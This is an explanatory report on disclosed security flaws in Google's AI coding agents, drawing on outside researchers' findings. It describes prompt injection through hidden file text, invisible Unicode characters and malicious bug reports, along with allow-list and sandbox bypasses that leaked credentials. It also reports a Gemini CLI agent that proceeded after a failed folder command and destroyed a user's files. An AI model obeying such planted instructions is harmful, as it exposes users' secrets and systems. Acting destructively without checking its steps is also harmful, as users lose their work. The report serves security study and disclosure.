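The attack tests measured how often a model follows planted instructions. Outside researchers looking for flaws in finished agents also study the code around the model, which determines whether a command needs approval and what the command can access. Most of the serious flaws they have reported in Google's coding agents involved a mistaken assumption in that code. Exploiting these flaws usually also required the model to follow a hidden instruction, but one of the worst required no action by the model.

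### Gemini CLI's first month

On 27 June 2025, two days after Google released Gemini CLI, the security company Tracebit reported that a malicious code project could make the tool run commands without the user noticing. The user only had to ask Gemini CLI to describe the code and then add one harmless-looking search command to the allow-list.

Three weaknesses made this possible. The model followed instructions buried in a long file that a programmer would be unlikely to read to the end. The program checked commands against the allow-list so loosely that a dangerous command attached to a search could pass as the search the user had approved. It also displayed commands in a way that could hide part of a long one.

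In Tracebit's demonstration, the hidden command sent the user's environment variables to an outside server. Environment variables are settings that a computer passes to its programs, and they often include passwords and access keys. The same flaw would have let an attacker delete files or take remote control of the machine.

Google first gave the report a priority of 2 and a severity of 4, treating it as a lower-level problem. On 23 July it changed both ratings to 1, the more serious end of the scale, and on 25 July it released a fix in Gemini CLI version 0.1.14. That version shows the malicious command clearly and asks the user to approve the extra programs in it. Several other people independently found the allow-list weakness in the four weeks between the report and the fix, so an attacker could have found it too.

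Google told Tracebit that its security model centred on sandboxing, and that anyone who ran the tool without a sandbox saw a constant red warning. Tracebit had run it without one, but that was the default. Even a sandbox might not have stopped the theft, since the default profile on a Mac still let commands use the internet when Google described it a year later.

Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and neither appeared to have the flaw. Both tools analysed commands more carefully, and their models seemed less likely to follow the hidden instructions.

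### Files lost without an attacker

In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, lost files to Gemini CLI with no attacker involved. He had asked it to move some coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, which links to Gupta's GitHub post, the command to create the folder reportedly failed, the agent carried on as if the folder existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. This is plausible because moving a file to a missing folder can rename the file instead, and the next file then takes the same name and replaces it.

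After several failed searches for the files, Gemini produced an apology for its "gross incompetence", which Slashdot reproduced. According to the apology, the folder command had probably failed silently. This explanation came from the model itself and may be wrong, but it fits the damage.

The agent needed to check that the folder existed before it moved anything. A confirmation step might not have helped, because each command would have looked reasonable to someone who also believed the folder was there. Sandboxing would not have helped much either if the agent was allowed to change the folder the files were in.

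### Jules and instructions nobody can see

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, an independent researcher, set out to publish a report a day on flaws in AI tools. Three concerned Jules, and *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises them.

The first report, on 13 August, showed that an injected instruction could make Jules leak private data, either by loading an image from an attacker's server or through its tool for reading websites. The Chrome design that Google published four months later has a fixed rule against this kind of leak, but nothing equivalent in Jules stopped Rehberger. The second report showed how an attacker could then control Jules remotely, because its virtual machine had unrestricted internet access.

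The third report described an attack that uses Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display. Unicode includes "tag" characters that most programs do not show on screen, but Gemini can read them. A bug report can therefore look like a request for one small change while also containing instructions that no human reader will notice.

Rehberger tested this with a harmless addition. Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* describes how Jules drew up a plan, went ahead with it without anyone's approval, added the hidden function to the code and ran it. Putting the "jules" label on the bug report also worked, because Jules copied the text with the invisible characters intact. The hidden request appeared in the plan's details, so a user who expanded each step could have caught it. Rehberger also found that Gemini did not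 always follow invisible text.

Rehberger had reported the underlying weakness in Gemini on 22 February 2024, and Google accepted it as a valid bug. Older models were not very good at following such text, but Gemini 2.5 followed it often. Rehberger reported the Jules version on 26 May 2025. When the post appeared on 15 August, nine days after Jules left beta, Rehberger could find no fix and had not heard from Google about its progress.

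In late November 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reported that Google had still not addressed the weakness in the model or the API, and that Gemini 3 was "exceptional" at following invisible instructions. It is unclear whether Google has fixed it in models released since. Unlike most prompt injection, this kind is easy for ordinary software to detect, because a program can search for the invisible characters by their character codes. Rehberger recommends that developers add such a search to their pipelines.

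Other companies also left flaws open. Rehberger's reports in the first half of August covered ten tools from several companies, and Willison found that an "alarming number" of the problems remained unfixed after the usual 90 or 120 days. Willison's explanation was that most of the fixes would have made the tools much less useful. That could apply to Jules's internet access, which it needs for installing software and reading documentation. It is a weaker justification for leaving the invisible characters in place, since users would rarely miss them if they were removed.

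### Bug reports that reach the agent

The next group of flaws affected automated pipelines, where Gemini CLI runs in headless mode. GitHub's Actions service carries out a list of steps, known as a workflow, whenever something happens in a project. In Gemini CLI's own repository, Google used a workflow in which Gemini read and sorted bug reports filed by anyone.

In December 2025 the security company Aikido reported that a malicious bug report could take over that agent. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that the workflow put the report's text directly into the model's instructions. Google had passed the text through environment variables, which stops a conventional program from running it as a command, but the model still read it and could obey it. This is the difference between SQL injection and prompt injection that the NCSC's David C had in mind.

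The agent could run only four kinds of command, which printed text or viewed, edited and commented on bug reports. But it also had keys for Gemini, Google Cloud and GitHub, and could use an allowed command to publish them in a public bug report. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy of the project with test credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days of the report.

Aikido found the same pattern in workflows from at least five Fortune 500 companies, some using other agents. By default, only people with permission to change a project can start Claude Code or Codex, though the project's owner can remove that restriction. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* quoted Daelman as saying that Gemini was "not an isolated case".

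### The advisory rated 10 out of 10

Four months later, on 24 April 2026, Google published an advisory on two more flaws in headless mode. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a public database of software flaws, lists a severity of 10.0, the maximum on the standard scale. The score describes an attack that a stranger could easily carry out over the internet, without any action by a user, and that could do serious damage beyond the program.

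One flaw was that Gemini CLI, when run headless, automatically trusted the workspace folder and loaded any settings it found there. A stranger could propose a change containing malicious settings, and a pipeline that used Gemini CLI to review the change would load them. SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* explains that this could run the attacker's commands outside the sandbox. The attack did not require the model to read or obey anything, so better training against prompt injection would not have helped.

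The other flaw was that Gemini CLI's auto-approving "yolo" mode ignored allow-lists, which limit the terminal commands the agent can use. Even if a project's owner allowed only a command that prints text, the agent could still run any command. Google had recommended a strict allow-list to projects that used Gemini CLI to sort bug reports submitted by the public.

Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. A headless run now needs an explicit statement that the folder is trusted, and yolo mode now respects the allow-list. The change broke some existing pipelines, and their owners had to review them by hand. Google told owners whose pipelines handle text from strangers to tighten them before switching on the same trust setting that safe pipelines use. An owner who switched it on without tightening the pipeline would have a working pipeline that kept much of the risk.

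The advisory credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes what the allow-list flaw could have led to. Pillar first targeted the repository of Draco, another Google open-source project that used a similar workflow. It filed a bug report there that made Gemini publish real credentials, including its API key. Pillar blanked the text immediately and told Google on 16 April. According to Lisichkin, the model had refused five other researchers who asked for secrets by name, but it followed Pillar's differently worded request.

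Pillar then studied Gemini CLI's own repository. By this time Google was withholding the GitHub access token from the agent, with a note in the workflow that it handled untrusted text. But an earlier step had saved a copy of the token on the same machine, where the agent could read it. An attacker with that token could have started a second workflow with more permissions and used it to change Gemini CLI's code, which Google would have distributed to users.

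Pillar demonstrated this full takeover only in its own copy of the project, and it loosened the model's instructions to make the first step easier. Lisichkin argues that such instructions aren't a reliable barrier, and the Draco test supports this. But the demonstration doesn't show how hard it would have been to get past the original instructions.

Google acknowledged the report the same day and disabled the workflow in several repositories on 17 April, a week before the advisory. Pillar had found it in at least eight other Google repositories, and traced its spread among outside projects to Google's example files and best-practices page. Lisichkin warns that the fix depends on which commands each owner allows. If any allowed command can read files, an injected instruction may still reach the secrets.

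### The same mistake at three companies

In August 2026, Meged presented a wider set of findings at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The findings covered Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex, each tested in its maker's own repository with the default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the companies therefore couldn't blame a careless user.

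In each case, one part of the system marked something as safe and another part relied on that label while holding more power. An audience member's notes on the talk, *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, record the details:

| Agent | Assumption that failed | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that passed the safety checks would be harmless when another program ran it | Anthropic patched this and two later flaws over about three months |
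| Gemini CLI | Secrets removed from the agent's own process were out of its reach | Google redesigned its rules on trust |
| Codex | Files left by a stage with few rights were safe for a later stage with more | OpenAI split the stages into separate jobs |

The notes also describe a second failure in Gemini CLI, in which the program checked the allow-list when it set up a tool but did not enforce it when the tool ran. Much of this overlaps with the April advisory. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* lists the same patched versions of Gemini CLI, so the talk is probably a fuller account of flaws Google had already fixed rather than evidence of new ones.

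A patch may not fully fix a flaw, as Anthropic's case shows. The company removed most terminal commands after Meged's first attack, but Meged then found another way to read files. Anthropic initially replied that the restriction on reading was never meant as a security barrier. All three companies have since fixed what Meged reported, but Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, warns that other organisations with similar workflows may still be exposed.

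### Antigravity

Antigravity, the successor, had a similar flaw. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a file-search tool that could run an attacker's code even in Antigravity's strictest mode, because the program ran the tool before applying that mode's restrictions. Pillar reported the flaw in early January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and later paid a reward, as CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* also reported.

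Google built Antigravity on code licensed from Windsurf, an earlier AI code editor, and Rehberger found that Antigravity launched with flaws he had reported to Windsurf in May 2025. Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes. At the time, Embrace The Red suggested that developers consider more mature agents with a better record of patching, such as Gemini CLI.

### Evidence of real attacks

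None of these reports documents a criminal attack on users of Google's agents. PointGuard AI said nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation of the Black Hat flaws when Meged disclosed them, but this doesn't rule out isolated attacks. Victims might not have known they were attacked, since Tracebit noted that Gemini CLI's ordinary logs seemed to keep the user's requests but not the model's replies or the commands it ran.

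In July 2025 a hacker used a similar method against Amazon's AI coding assistant, planting commands that told it to wipe users' computers, according to a 404 Media report cited in CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google's AI coding assistant*.

Several of those who reported the flaws sell security products. Tracebit sells decoys that reveal intruders, while Aikido and Pillar sell tools that scan workflows for the kind of flaw they reported. They benefit if readers are alarmed, which is a reason to read phrases such as "full supply-chain compromise" with caution. But Google confirmed the most important findings by fixing them, and its advisory gave the allow-list and workspace trust flaws the highest possible severity score.

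The essay *We cannot simulate AI security research* makes a different complaint, that most reports of this kind describe the attack incompletely and never run it from start to finish. This objection could apply to Aikido's test on a private copy and Pillar's takeover of its own copy. It applies much less to Tracebit's demonstration, which ran the whole attack on the released product with default settings, and Pillar's Draco test exposed real credentials.

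All of the reports concern coding agents rather than Mariner or Computer Use. This is weak evidence that those two were safer, because anyone could read Gemini CLI's code and file a bug report in its repository, while only subscribers to one Google plan in the United States could use Mariner. Each developer writes the code that runs their Computer Use agent, so a flaw in that agent may never become public.
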